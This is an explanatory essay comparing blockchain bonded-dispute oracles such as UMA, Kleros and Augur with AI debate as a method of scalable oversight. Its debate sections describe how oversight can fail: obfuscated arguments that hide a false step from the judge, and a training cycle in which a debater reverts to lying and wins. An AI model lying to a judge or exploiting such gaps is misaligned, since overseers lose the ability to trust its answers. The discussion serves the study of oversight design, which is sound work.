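# Bonded dispute games as evidence about AI debate: Augur, Kleros, UMA and Reality.eth

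## Bonded disputes and AI debate: how each works

A bonded dispute game settles a question of fact by having people post money behind their answers, which they lose if the final ruling goes against them. AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Blockchain projects have run bonded disputes with real money since the late 2010s. Researchers have worked on AI debate since 2018, mostly through theory and experiments. Few authors have compared the two, although both rely on the assumption that a false answer will not survive an opponent who gains by exposing it. How much we can learn about debate from bonded games depends on how similarly the two work.

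### Oracles and prediction markets

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, without a central operator. Some blockchains also run programs, called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out when a condition is met. These programs cannot look up information outside the blockchain, because every computer on the network runs the same program and has to reach the same result. *Oracles*, a page in the Ethereum blockchain's documentation, gives the example of a contract that fetches an exchange rate from an ordinary price service. As the rate changes, different computers get different numbers and can no longer agree on the state of the blockchain.

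The usual solution to this problem is an oracle, a system that reports facts about the outside world to a program on a blockchain. Once the report is on the ledger, every computer reads the same value, and the program acts on it whether or not it is true. An automated feed may be good enough for an exchange rate, but somebody has to read the evidence and interpret the wording to answer a question like "Did the two governments sign an agreement before April?" Bonded disputes mostly handle questions of this second kind.

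Many such questions come from prediction markets, where people trade claims on future events. Usually, a share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) explain in *SoK*, their survey of blockchain-based markets, that a share trading at 54 cents suggests traders put the chance at roughly 54%. The winners' money comes from the losers or from a fund the operator set aside before trading began, so someone has to declare which shares won, a step called settlement. On Polymarket, a leading prediction market, each question has a written rule stating what counts as the event and often which sources decide it. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) covers 2.37 million Polymarket markets and 1.24 billion trades up to September 2026.

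Settling a market is a different task from forecasting. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, likens it to fact-checking, since the event is in the past and the task is to determine whether it happened, given the evidence and the stated criteria. But someone can make a lot of money from a wrong answer. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the obvious attack. When the true outcome becomes clear, shares in the losing outcome trade near zero. An attacker can buy a million of them at one cent each for $10,000, and they pay $1 million if a false ruling goes through.

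A company can avoid some of this by having its own staff decide outcomes, as the US exchange Kalshi does. This takes staff time on every market and requires traders to trust one firm. Bonded disputes rely on strangers instead, with financial incentives to keep them honest.

### A bonded dispute, step by step

Suppose a market's payout depends on whether a central bank raised its interest rate in March. When the month is over, Ana proposes "Yes" and posts a bond of $100. Others then have a fixed time to object, usually hours or a few days. If nobody does, "Yes" becomes final without a judge looking at the question, and Ana gets her bond back, often with a small reward. An oracle that accepts a bonded answer unless someone challenges it in time is called an optimistic oracle.

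Ben, however, has read in the bank's announcement that the rate did not change, so he posts his own bond behind "No". This begins the escalation, in which the dispute moves to a higher stake, a larger panel or a more authoritative tribunal because someone has contested the current answer. Under the rules in Realitio's *White paper*, each new answer needs at least double the previous bond and restarts the clock. Ben must therefore post at least $200, and anyone who then wants to restore "Yes" must post at least $400. Ten doublings turn the original $100 into $102,400. Other systems ask for an equal bond and send a persistent dispute to a vote instead of repeatedly doubling the bond.

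If one side stops paying, the last answer stands. Otherwise, the case goes to a final tribunal. Reality.eth, which the white paper describes, lets anyone pay a named arbitrator for a ruling, and Kleros can fill that role with a jury drawn from its token holders. UMA, which settles disputes for Polymarket, uses a token vote, in which each holder's vote is weighted by the number of tokens they have staked. Augur's last resort is a fork, which splits its token into rival versions, one for each answer, and holders must choose which to keep. If the tribunal in Ana's case rules "No", Ben recovers his bond and takes some or all of hers.

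Rahman and colleagues sketch a longer chain, in which an approved proposer gives an answer, anyone may dispute it, token holders vote, and an administrator can overrule the vote. The last resort is the ordinary courts, which could compensate people after a wrong payout but would not stop it.

Most questions never get past Ana's step. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposed answers and 1,604 disputes on Polymarket, about one dispute per hundred proposals. The count alone doesn't show whether nearly all the answers were right or whether some wrong ones went through because nobody was checking.

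### An AI debate, step by step

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor correctly judge the work of a more capable AI system. A developer can train a system by rewarding the outputs that people approve of, but this only works while people can tell good output from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the regress that can follow when they can't. A flaw in an answer may be too subtle for a person to notice, so a second system could point it out. The person may then be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, and need someone to point out flaws in the criticism, and so on. The paper proposes turning this regress into a game.

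Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI system submits a software change too large for the judge to review in full. Its opponent claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces through the function to show that the value is right. The opponent disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, claiming that the library does not behave that way. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge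 now only has to look up a version number, and whichever system is right about it wins the debate.

The verdict is also the training signal. Rewarding the winner makes its behaviour in that debate more likely in future, and penalising the loser makes its behaviour less likely. If lies lose often enough, training should favour honest answers. Irving and colleagues rest the whole scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a hypothesis to test. Because human time is limited, they also suggest that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most of the training debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

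A judge's confidence is a poor sign that a debate has gone far enough. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters recommend a holiday. Bali looks better than Alaska until one debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. That seems decisive until the other mentions the expedited passport service. The debate therefore ends only when it reaches a limit on statements, or when one debater sees no reply that could change the judge's mind and resigns.

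*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a rival method, calls debate the leading protocol in the field. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

### A larger court or a smaller question

Side by side, the parts of the two games correspond fairly well.

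| | Bonded dispute | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Usually anyone who posts a bond behind an answer | An AI system that gives an answer |
| Challenger | Anyone willing to stake money against it | A second AI system, set up as the opponent |
| Stake | Money, which the losing side forfeits | Training reward, which one side gains and the other loses |
| Judge | Nobody if the answer goes unchallenged; otherwise the final tribunal, if someone calls on it | A human, or a model trained to predict the human's verdict |
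| What ends the game | The clock runs out, or the tribunal rules | A limit on statements or a resignation, then the judge's verdict |

Two rows of the table omit important differences. A challenger in a bonded dispute is a volunteer and may not turn up, while in debate the developer always supplies one. A bond also acts on people who already have their own reasons for wanting a particular ruling, such as shares in the market, whereas the reward in debate shapes the debaters themselves.

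The biggest structural difference between the games is how they handle a hard case. Bonded escalation usually keeps the question the same and raises the stake or enlarges the court. For example, the question "Did the bank raise its rate in March?" stays the same when the bond rises from $100 to $400 and when the dispute reaches the jury. Rahman and colleagues endorse taking this further, with larger panels and higher bonds at each appeal, so that capturing the court costs more the longer a dispute lasts.

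Recursive oversight keeps the judge the same and makes the question smaller. The software example does this informally, and Irving and colleagues give an example with exact arithmetic. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. For a range of about a billion, this takes about 30 splits. The judge, who could never have counted the primes, only has to do a little addition and subtraction and check whether one number is prime.

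A larger court helps only if its members can answer the full question and have reason to answer it honestly. Narrowing the dispute to a smaller question requires much less ability from the judge, but the challenger has to find the piece that is wrong. This method fails, even when the judge makes no mistakes, if a false argument is split into so many plausible steps that an honest challenger cannot find the faulty one. Such an argument is called an obfuscated argument.

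The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some blockchain disputes concern computations rather than events, and in those the parties do narrow the question. Olding's *Onchain Dispute Games* describes bisection games, which cut a disputed computation down until the chain needs to check only a small part of it. One earlier version of AI debate dropped recursion and required the debater to write out the whole argument for the judge.

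Some questions about the world may also shrink in this way. Liu and colleagues sorted 3,323 UMA votes by result and found that 1,792 of them, or 54%, ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. Many of those disputes probably depended on a date and a clause in the rules, which one careful reader could have checked, but UMA still put them to a vote of its token holders.

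### What counts as a truthful resolution

Judging whether any of this works requires a standard that does not depend on who won. A truthful resolution is the ruling that the question's own rules and the public evidence support. The definition includes the rules because a market pays out on its written terms, which can differ from what people take the question to mean. In the "too early" cases, for example, a "Yes" may be untruthful on Monday, when the rules do not yet permit an answer, and truthful on Friday, when they do.

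The protocols often use a different standard. Liu and colleagues point out that where a token vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct outcome, so the system can never be wrong by its own standard. In March 2025, for example, traders on Polymarket had put roughly $7 million through a market that would pay "Yes" if Ukraine agreed to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to Liu and colleagues, no qualifying agreement existed, but the final ruling was "Yes". The protocol therefore recorded a false answer as correct. Nechepurenko uses "oracle finality" only for the point at which the ordinary challenge route can no longer change an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

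Debate theory has a version of the same problem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. A proof that debate reaches the right answer therefore shows only that it reaches the answer those judgments support, even if those judgments are mistaken.

An outside check would need labels from someone who read the rules and the evidence without relying on the official ruling, and such labels are rare. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, ran five AI models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets, and the best model matched UMA's ruling in 232. The study treats UMA's ruling as the ground truth, so it counts the other 27 as the model's mistakes, though some could equally be UMA's. Kota's test of AI models on 1,189 Kalshi questions has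 the same limit, because its labels are Kalshi's own decisions. Both studies therefore measure agreement with the official ruling. *Whether Is Not When* comes closer to an independent reading, since it dates each event by the first Web report that satisfies the market's rule and ignores when the oracle ruled, but it checks only timing and not whether the ruling was right.

Debate experiments have an advantage here because they can use exam questions with known answers. This makes them less realistic, since debate is meant for questions without known answers.

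Some questions have no single right answer. *SoK* mentions a market on whether a US strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility, where the two governments gave different accounts and no neutral party could visit the site. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) cites a market on the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, which Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won, although the market could mark only one outcome true. When the rules and evidence do not determine one answer, a ruling is neither truthful nor untruthful, and scoring it as either would distort an accuracy figure. Such cases are hard to count. Only 68 of the 3,323 UMA votes ended in "unknown", but voters can also return "Yes" or "No" to a question that had no determinate answer.

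## The argument that the threat of appeal keeps answers honest

Bonded oracles accept most answers without checking them. Their designers argue that this is safe because a proposer who expects the final tribunal to rule truthfully also expects to lose the bond if someone objects to a false answer, and so gives a true one. Nobody then has a reason to object, and the tribunal rarely sits. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) states that "when lying costs more than it's worth, the truth becomes inevitable". Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2018), in *Augur*, the white paper for that prediction market, base its incentives on the "credible threat of a fork" and the belief that the fork would reach the right outcome. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, apply the argument to work done by AI agents rather than market questions, and expect correctness wherever "exposing error is cheaper than committing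 it".

Legal economists made a similar argument about ordinary courts before blockchains existed. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, pointed out that litigants often know when a court has made a mistake. The right to appeal uses that knowledge at low cost, since the higher court hears only some cases. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, added that a judge who can foresee an appeal will avoid the ruling that would provoke it, so the appeal need not happen. In the 2006 paper's basic model, the threat of appeal deters only errors that are larger than the cost of an appeal. If an appeal costs a litigant $200, a judge can make a ruling that is wrong by $150 without provoking one.

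### What a false answer has to risk

Suppose a false answer earns its proposer G if it goes through and costs a bond of B if it fails. Let q be the chance that someone challenges the answer and the tribunal rejects it. On average the proposer makes (1 − q)G − qB, which is a loss when

q > G / (G + B).

With G = $100 and B = $900, the threshold is 10%, so someone whose lies succeeded eight times in nine would still lose money. If the tribunal rules correctly only 80% of the time, deterrence still works as long as people challenge more than one false answer in eight.

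The size of G matters a lot, though. In the attack from the previous section, someone spends $10,000 on nearly worthless shares that pay $1 million after a false ruling. Success brings a profit of $990,000, and failure costs the bond plus the $10,000. With a $900 bond, the attack loses money on average only if the chance of failure exceeds 98.9%. Lowering that threshold back to 10% would require a bond of $8.9 million. A modest bond therefore deters a casual liar much better than a trader with a large position. Escalation can raise the stakes later, but only after somebody has objected.

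### When a challenge pays

Now suppose a challenger knows that an answer is false. The challenger posts a bond equal to the proposer's, spends c on evidence and fees, and wins or loses B depending on the ruling. If the tribunal is right with probability a, the challenger makes aB − (1 − a)B − c on average. That is a profit when

a > 1/2 + c/(2B).

With a $900 bond and $90 in costs, challenging a false answer is profitable on average only if the tribunal is right more than 55% of the time. With a $100 bond and the same costs, the tribunal must be right more than 95% of the time. The bond also discourages bad challenges. Someone who disputes a true answer wins only when the tribunal errs, so with the $900 bond they lose money on average unless the tribunal is right less than 45% of the time.

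UMA's documentation describes the same two purposes for its bonds. The prospect of a share of the proposer's forfeited bond encourages people to review answers, and the disputer's own bond discourages mistaken disputes. Because the winner gets only a portion of the loser's bond, the required accuracy is higher than the formula gives. If the portion were half, the $900 challenge would require a tribunal to be right about 73% of the time.

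Both calculations leave out the cost of finding a false answer, which grows as false answers become rarer. If a check costs $9 and one answer in 100 is false, a checker spends $900 on average to find one, which uses up the whole bond. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves a general result of this kind, known as the verifier's dilemma. When checkers report only pass or fail and honest checking costs something, no reward scheme has a stable outcome in which proposers always answer honestly and checkers always check. This is because checking wastes money if everyone is honest, but lying becomes profitable once people stop checking.

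A mixture of honesty and lying can be stable. Suppose there is one checker, the tribunal never errs, a lie earns $100, the bond is $900 and a check costs $9. The incentives balance when proposers lie 1% of the time and the checker looks at 10% of answers. False answers are then rare, but 90% of them go through. A bond ten times larger cuts lying to 0.1%, which supports the designers' case, but it also cuts checking to about 1%.

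Shi and Joo's central condition has the same structure. They require the bond to exceed the cost of a challenge divided by the estimated probability of an error, and conclude that truth-telling is then the only rational choice. But the probability of an error falls as answers become more honest, so a bond that satisfies the condition today may fail it later. Shi and Joo partly concede this, writing that challengers may put the chance of an error close to zero on obscure tasks. They suggest paying some people to investigate even when it would otherwise be unprofitable. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking the outputs of neural networks, adds random audits that users fund through their fees. In the $900 example, accurate audits of slightly more than 10% of answers would deter lying even if nobody volunteered to challenge answers.

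These remedies matter because the usual argument for optimistic systems assumes that at least one honest party will take part. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) questions that assumption and notes that even a diligent checker may not earn enough to cover the cost of the work.

### Reasoning back from the final tribunal

Designers extend deterrence to several stages through backward induction, a game theory method that starts from the last move. In the earlier example, the question is whether the central bank raised its rate, and the true answer is "No". With more stages, a small jury and then a final court can review the first proposal.

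Suppose everyone expects the final court to rule "No". If the jury rules "Yes", somebody can profit by appealing. The jurors can foresee this, and if their pay depends on the final result, they will vote "No". Ben can then expect to win before the jury, so he will challenge a "Yes" from Ana. Ana can foresee the challenge, so she proposes "No". Nobody objects, so neither the jury nor the court hears the question.

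Kleros pays each round's fees and forfeited deposits to the jurors who agreed with the result of the last appeal. In *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, Lesaege, George and Ast (2021) argue that jurors who expect others to appeal wrong rulings can treat the final result as independent of their own votes, so they have little to gain from following a mistaken majority in their own round. A lone juror who voted for the eventual winner collects all of that round's fees and forfeited deposits. Because fees rise steeply with each appeal, Lesaege and colleagues expect most parties to stop early or not appeal at all.

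Every step of the induction needs someone who knows the answer, can afford the next stake and stands to gain more than the appeal costs. The induction can also support a wrong answer. If everyone expected the final court to rule "Yes" by mistake, Ana would propose "Yes" and Ben would stay silent. Realitio's white paper acknowledges that people who post bonds are betting on what the arbitrator would decide, and that Reality.eth "passes the problem on" to the arbitrator instead of solving it. On this account, the bonds make ordinary cases fast and cheap, and the people who were wrong pay for the expensive ones.

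### The price of corrupting the tribunal

So the optimistic view also needs a reason to trust the last stage, and for systems that rely on token holders that reason is economic. Designers compare the cost of corruption, which is what an attacker must spend or lose to force a false ruling, with what the attacker would earn from that ruling.

UMA's documentation says that an attacker with enough money can corrupt any oracle, and UMA aims to make the attack unprofitable. It defines the cost of an attack as the price of 51% of the voting tokens, and the possible profit as the total an attacker could extract from every contract relying on the vote. If the tokens that take part in votes are worth $100 million, a majority costs about $51 million, so the total an attacker could extract must be less than that. UMA proposes to maintain this gap by charging the contracts fees and using the money to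 buy and destroy tokens, which should raise the price of the rest.

Augur's version puts more weight on what happens to the attacker's tokens afterwards. When the token forks, the version to which holders move the most tokens settles the market. Peterson and colleagues expect traders to abandon a version built on a false answer, so its tokens should become worthless. The attacker must move at least as many tokens as the honest holders do, and loses their value by doing so. The attack is unprofitable when

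I < (P − P_f) × S × M.

Here, I is all the money an attacker could capture, P is the token's normal price, P_f is its price in the false version, M is the number of tokens, and S is the share that moves to the true version. If S is more than half, the attack is impossible however much the attacker spends, because too few tokens remain.

Suppose Augur's open markets hold $10 million. Peterson and colleagues assume that outside markets which copy Augur's rulings hold at most half that amount, so an attacker could capture up to $15 million. They also assume that at least 20% of tokens move to the true version and that false tokens are worth nothing, so the attacker loses at least 20% of the token's total market value. The attack is therefore sure to lose money if that total exceeds $75 million, or 7.5 times the money in Augur's own markets.

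The multiple depends heavily on the assumptions. Peterson and colleagues also work through a harsher scenario, in which only 5% of tokens move to the true version, the outside markets hold twice as much as Augur's, and false tokens keep 5% of their value. The required multiple is then about 63. They acknowledge that nobody can be certain an attack would be unprofitable, because nobody can measure the outside markets. An attacker may also have a cheaper option than buying tokens. UMA's *Known issues* warns that the guarantee may fail if a small bribe is enough to control the votes.

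### The 2018 argument for debate

The theoretical case for AI debate also works backwards from a final decision, but it concerns how hard a question a limited judge can settle. Irving and colleagues take their answer from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. It stands in for what a limited judge can do. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of the paper's examples is finding the perfect move in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A polynomial-time judge working alone appears unable to answer many PSPACE questions.

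Let H be the judge's procedure and q the question. If one debater may offer a statement x, the judge can settle questions whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies them, such as a completed puzzle. With an opponent who replies y, the first debater can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". By a standard theorem, any PSPACE question can be written in this alternating form with only polynomially many turns. Irving and colleagues conclude that for any such question there is a polynomial-time judge who would reach the right answer if both debaters played perfectly.

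A debate is manageable for the judge because it follows a single line of argument. If each of 20 turns allows ten possible statements, there are 10^20 possible debates, but the judge reads only one. A debater on the correct side has a winning reply to anything the opponent says, so that one debate is evidence about all the others. Similarly, a beginner who can count the score can tell which of two Go experts won without understanding their moves.

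The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power that takes.
- The judge applies H without error. The theorem also allows a different judge for each problem, whereas developers have to work with people.
- The number and length of the statements grow only polynomially.
- The game is zero-sum, which leaves the debaters no reason to collude.
- When debaters show the judge part of a document or an image, they cannot fake it.

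Training adds two more assumptions, that developers can find nearly perfect play and that such play is honest. Irving and colleagues leave both open and describe the complexity results as "analogies only". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the first assumption in the list. In its protocols, the debater with the correct answer expects the larger payoff even with limited computing power.

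Finding good play may be the harder problem. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters being able to learn it. They construct problems on which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes by the learner. For any number d above 1, they find problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes when the judge errs k times. These are worst cases, so real training could go much better, but the 2018 theorem doesn't rule them out.

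Irving and colleagues describe a possible training failure that resembles the verifier's dilemma. Both debaters become honest, then lose the ability to expose lies for lack of practice. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Having an opponent in every debate is therefore not enough, because the opponent must also stay able to expose lies. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

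### Betting on the judge's opinion

Christiano proposed combining bonds with debate in 2014, before much had been written about either and four years before he co-wrote the debate paper. His essay, *Of arguments and wagers* (republished as Christiano, 2020), describes Alice and Bob, who disagree about a subject, and Judy, who has little time and knows less than either of them.

In the simplest version, Judy asks each side to bet $100 that she would agree with them after hearing the arguments. If one side refuses, she settles the case without a hearing. The prospect of a hearing before Judy deters dishonest answers in the same way as the threat of appeal to a tribunal.

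Both may accept, since each may honestly expect to win. Suppose each thinks their chance of winning is two-thirds and will risk $2 to gain $1. Judy can take both bets, collect $2 from the loser, pay $1 to the winner and keep $1 whatever she decides. She then raises the stakes. If Alice and Bob come to roughly agree on the odds, she learns a probability without hearing the argument. Otherwise she continues until her guaranteed profit is enough to pay for her time, then hears the argument with no financial reason to favour either side.

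Christiano then applies the same method to the claims within an argument. If Bob gives a false figure for the number of trees in North America, Alice can challenge his figure for one country, then for one region, until they disagree about a single hill. Judy has to inspect only that hill, and only if Alice and Bob are both willing to bet on their answers. The scheme combines the rising stakes of bonded oracles with the narrowing questions of recursive oversight.

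Points representing Judy's attention can replace the money. One point might stand for a minute of her time, and a debater who runs out can make no more claims. To limit the role of luck, Christiano suggests that with N similar claims, no single bet should exceed about 1/√N of the total pool, or a tenth for 100 claims. He designed the scheme for supervising very intelligent machines, where the overseer's time would be scarce. As in Reality.eth, though, the bets are about the judge's opinion, so they reveal the truth only to the extent that Judy would recognise it.

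### What the optimistic view predicts

UMA reports that 98.6% of requests settle without a dispute and treats this as evidence that honesty pays. Disputes should be rare if the optimistic view is right, but they are also rare in the earlier example with a $900 bond, where only one answer in 1,000 is disputed and nine in 1,000 are false but go unchallenged.

The accuracy of unchallenged answers is therefore a much better test. If the argument is right, nearly all of them should be true when checked against the rules and the evidence, even in markets where a false answer would earn far more than the bond. Errors should be most common where checking is expensive or the bond is small. Shi and Joo expect better AI models to push the cost of finding errors towards zero. If they do, unchallenged answers should become more accurate as people start using such models to check them.

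The view also predicts that attackers will fail and lose money, or will work out the odds and not try. A failed attack is stronger evidence than a year without attacks, because it shows that someone noticed the false answer, paid to oppose it and won. A single profitable attack wouldn't refute the view if the gain exceeded the cost of corruption, since the designers' formulas predict success in that case. Such an attack would count heavily against the view if the system was safe according to those formulas.

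## The argument that escalation rewards predicting the verdict

Deterrence depends on a final tribunal that people expect to rule truthfully. In Kleros and UMA, that tribunal is a group of voters who gain money by siding with the majority and can lose money by opposing it, whatever the facts are. Critics conclude that a voter who wants the money should predict the other votes, and that further appeals only add more people making the same prediction.

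### Coordination and the beauty contest

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name "heads" or "tails", with a prize if their partner named the same one. According to a history published by Kleros, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When he asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York without conferring, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon. A Schelling point is an answer that people who cannot confer pick because each wants to match the others.

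Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed using this effect to report facts to a blockchain (Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*). In a simple version, each voter earns a reward for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. If the reward is $10, the payoffs are:

| | You vote "No" | You vote "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "No" | $10 | $0 |
| Most others vote "Yes" | $0 | $10 |

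Suppose the true answer is "No". Voters do best by voting "No" if they expect each other to be honest, but they do equally well by voting "Yes" if they all expect "Yes". Designers rely on the truth being the Schelling point because it is the one answer that strangers can each find independently. That is plausible for a question like whether it rained in Paris this morning.

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. A shrewd reader ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will expect others to choose. Rahman and colleagues apply the comparison to token votes, though they think the votes often work because the truth is an obvious choice for voters trying to match each other. The critics' case therefore rests on questions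 where the truth is not an obvious choice.

### When matching and truth come apart

One such case is evidence that takes effort to read. Suppose reading the file costs a juror $4 of her time. If the other jurors are voting at random, she has an even chance of matching them whether she reads it or not, so reading wastes $4. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, prove that under any payment based on the share of jurors who agree, no juror gains by being the first to make an effort. They also prove that for every stable pattern of voting that probably gives the right ruling, there is another in which each juror votes the opposite way and the ruling is wrong with the same probability.

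Their simulations are more encouraging. One hundred jurors began by making some effort and voting honestly, then adjusted to each other's votes over 50 rounds. When rewards were small, rulings were mostly random. When rewards were above a threshold, the majority usually found the truth if enough jurors judged better with more effort, but usually reached the wrong answer if most jurors judged worse with more effort.

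In a 2018 pilot, Kleros had jurors decide whether images showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu dog of an internet meme. About 70% of votes were "not doge", so a lazy juror might have voted that way every time. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* estimates that she would have lost about 49 more deposits than she won. That result may not hold for contract disputes, because reading a contract takes far more effort than looking at a picture.

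In the pilot, a portrait of Doge Leonardo Loredan arguably belonged on the list, because "doge" was the title of Venice's chief magistrate. Kleros points out that a juror who knew this might still vote "not doge", because she would not expect her fellow jurors to know it. Explanatory text inside the image seemed to help. It informs each juror and also lets her know that the others have seen it.

Eleven images showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat. The court's policy asked only whether an image contained a doge, and a literal reading favours accepting all eleven. Jurors accepted two early images and rejected the other nine, most of the later ones unanimously. Kleros describes this as a precedent forming. The rulings moved away from the literal rule while becoming easier to predict.

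Tan's *Kleros: gaming in justice* compares this kind of convergence to the schoolroom rumour that you should answer "C" when stuck. If jurors believe that other jurors follow such a rule, they profit by following it too. In a reply with the same title, Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, expects diverse juries and well-written court policies to prevent this.

A large holder can also lead others to vote for a false answer. Rahman and colleagues warn that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when big holders visibly back a false answer early, and they cite the vote on the Ukraine minerals market. Secret ballots solve only part of the problem, because voters may already know what the holder wants. If voters expect someone with 40% of the votes to choose "Yes", they can work out that "Yes" needs only about a sixth of the remaining votes to win.

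In the doge pilot, anyone could see votes as jurors cast them. Kleros reasoned that if jurors were copying one another, few would vote for the losing side after the other side had secured a majority. Of 35 losing votes, 11 came after that point, against about 13 expected if the order was random. That gap could easily be chance, so the pilot gives no convincing sign of copying. However, the sample is small, and no juror held anywhere near 40% of a large market's votes.

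### A bribe that may cost nothing

Prediction also makes voters vulnerable to an unusual bribe, which Andrew Miller devised and Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, analysed. P is the normal reward and epsilon is a small extra sum. The attacker makes a binding promise to pay P + epsilon to everyone who votes falsely, but only if the false answer loses. With a $10 reward, an extra $1 and a true answer of "No", the payoffs become:

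| | You vote "No" (true) | You vote "Yes" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "No" | $10 | $11, from the attacker |
| Most others vote "Yes" | $0 | $10, the normal reward |

"Yes" pays better in both rows. A voter who is certain the attack will fail still earns more by joining it, because the attacker bears the risk of failure. If everyone reasons this way, "Yes" wins, the promise lapses and the attacker pays nothing.

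With 101 voters, the attacker has to set aside at most $550, enough to pay 50 voters on the losing side $11 each. If voters in the minority also forfeit a $100 deposit, the attacker must promise them $111 each, or $5,550 in all, but a successful attack still costs only the temporary use of the money.

The table leaves out the case where one vote decides the result. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the attack, DanielVarga's *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015), questioned whether false voting is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. If the other 100 votes split evenly, either choice earns $10. A 51–50 vote for the truth is therefore also stable, and it costs the attacker the full $550. But voters who cannot confer would struggle to arrange such an exact split. Buterin considered having everyone mix true and false votes in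 agreed proportions, and found that each voter would do better by always voting falsely.

A rival with money on the true answer could make a counter-offer. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that the loser of such a contest pays and the winner does not, so an attacker who might face a richer opponent takes a serious risk. A reply to that post cites the US takeover fight *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* as a case where one party made shareholders such an offer and the other responded with a similar one. Some voters will also refuse a bribe or never hear about it. Buterin himself acknowledged that such voting schemes might work in practice, just as Bitcoin has survived despite a similar weakness.

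### Appeals, larger juries and forks

Lesaege and colleagues reply that an attacker would have to bribe more than one jury. Each appeal in Kleros doubles the number of jurors and adds one, so a panel of 3 grows to 7, 15 and then 31. Because jurors' pay depends on the outcome of the last appeal, bribing one panel does not make it safe for its jurors to vote falsely. Sharma adds that nobody can identify the later jurors in advance, but concedes that collusion is more likely when the pool is small. Kleros reports that its pilot showed "a fair amount of resistance" to these bribes.

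If an attacker captures even the largest court, the designers' last defence is a fork, as in Augur. The community would adopt a copy of Kleros with the ruling reversed. As of 2021, Lesaege and colleagues had proposed a formal procedure for this but had not built it. They acknowledge that a fork would not stop the attacker from deciding the case that caused it.

The reply depends on someone paying for each appeal and on jurors expecting the last court to be honest. Buterin examined a related repair, in which each round of voting decides who deserved payment in the previous round. He found that if voters expect an attacker to buy some future round, they have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in every earlier one. Appeals therefore protect the first jury only as long as jurors believe the final jury is too expensive to buy.

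Lesaege and colleagues argue that bribing a majority of token holders would be expensive because a corrupt ruling would lower the token's price. They estimate that the bribe must exceed half of the total expected loss. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) gives a reason to doubt this kind of estimate. In Bitcoin-style mining, which the paper studies, a small miner barely changes an attack's chance of success and so needs compensation only for that small change. Suppose the same is true of 1,000 token holders, each with $1,000 to lose and each able to raise the attack's chance of success by 0.1%. Each holder's expected loss from helping is then $1, and compensating a majority costs about $500 instead of $500,000. Spreading votes among more people can therefore make each vote cheaper to buy, even though it makes a jury harder to buy outright.

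### No recourse to the facts

*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) compares two situations. In one, the truth is B and 20% of voters are attackers or bribed. In the other, the truth is A and 80% are. Both can produce 80% of votes for B, and a program that reads only the votes cannot tell them apart. When the vote is final, pointing to the evidence achieves nothing once attackers control the majority, because nobody in the system has the authority to act on it.

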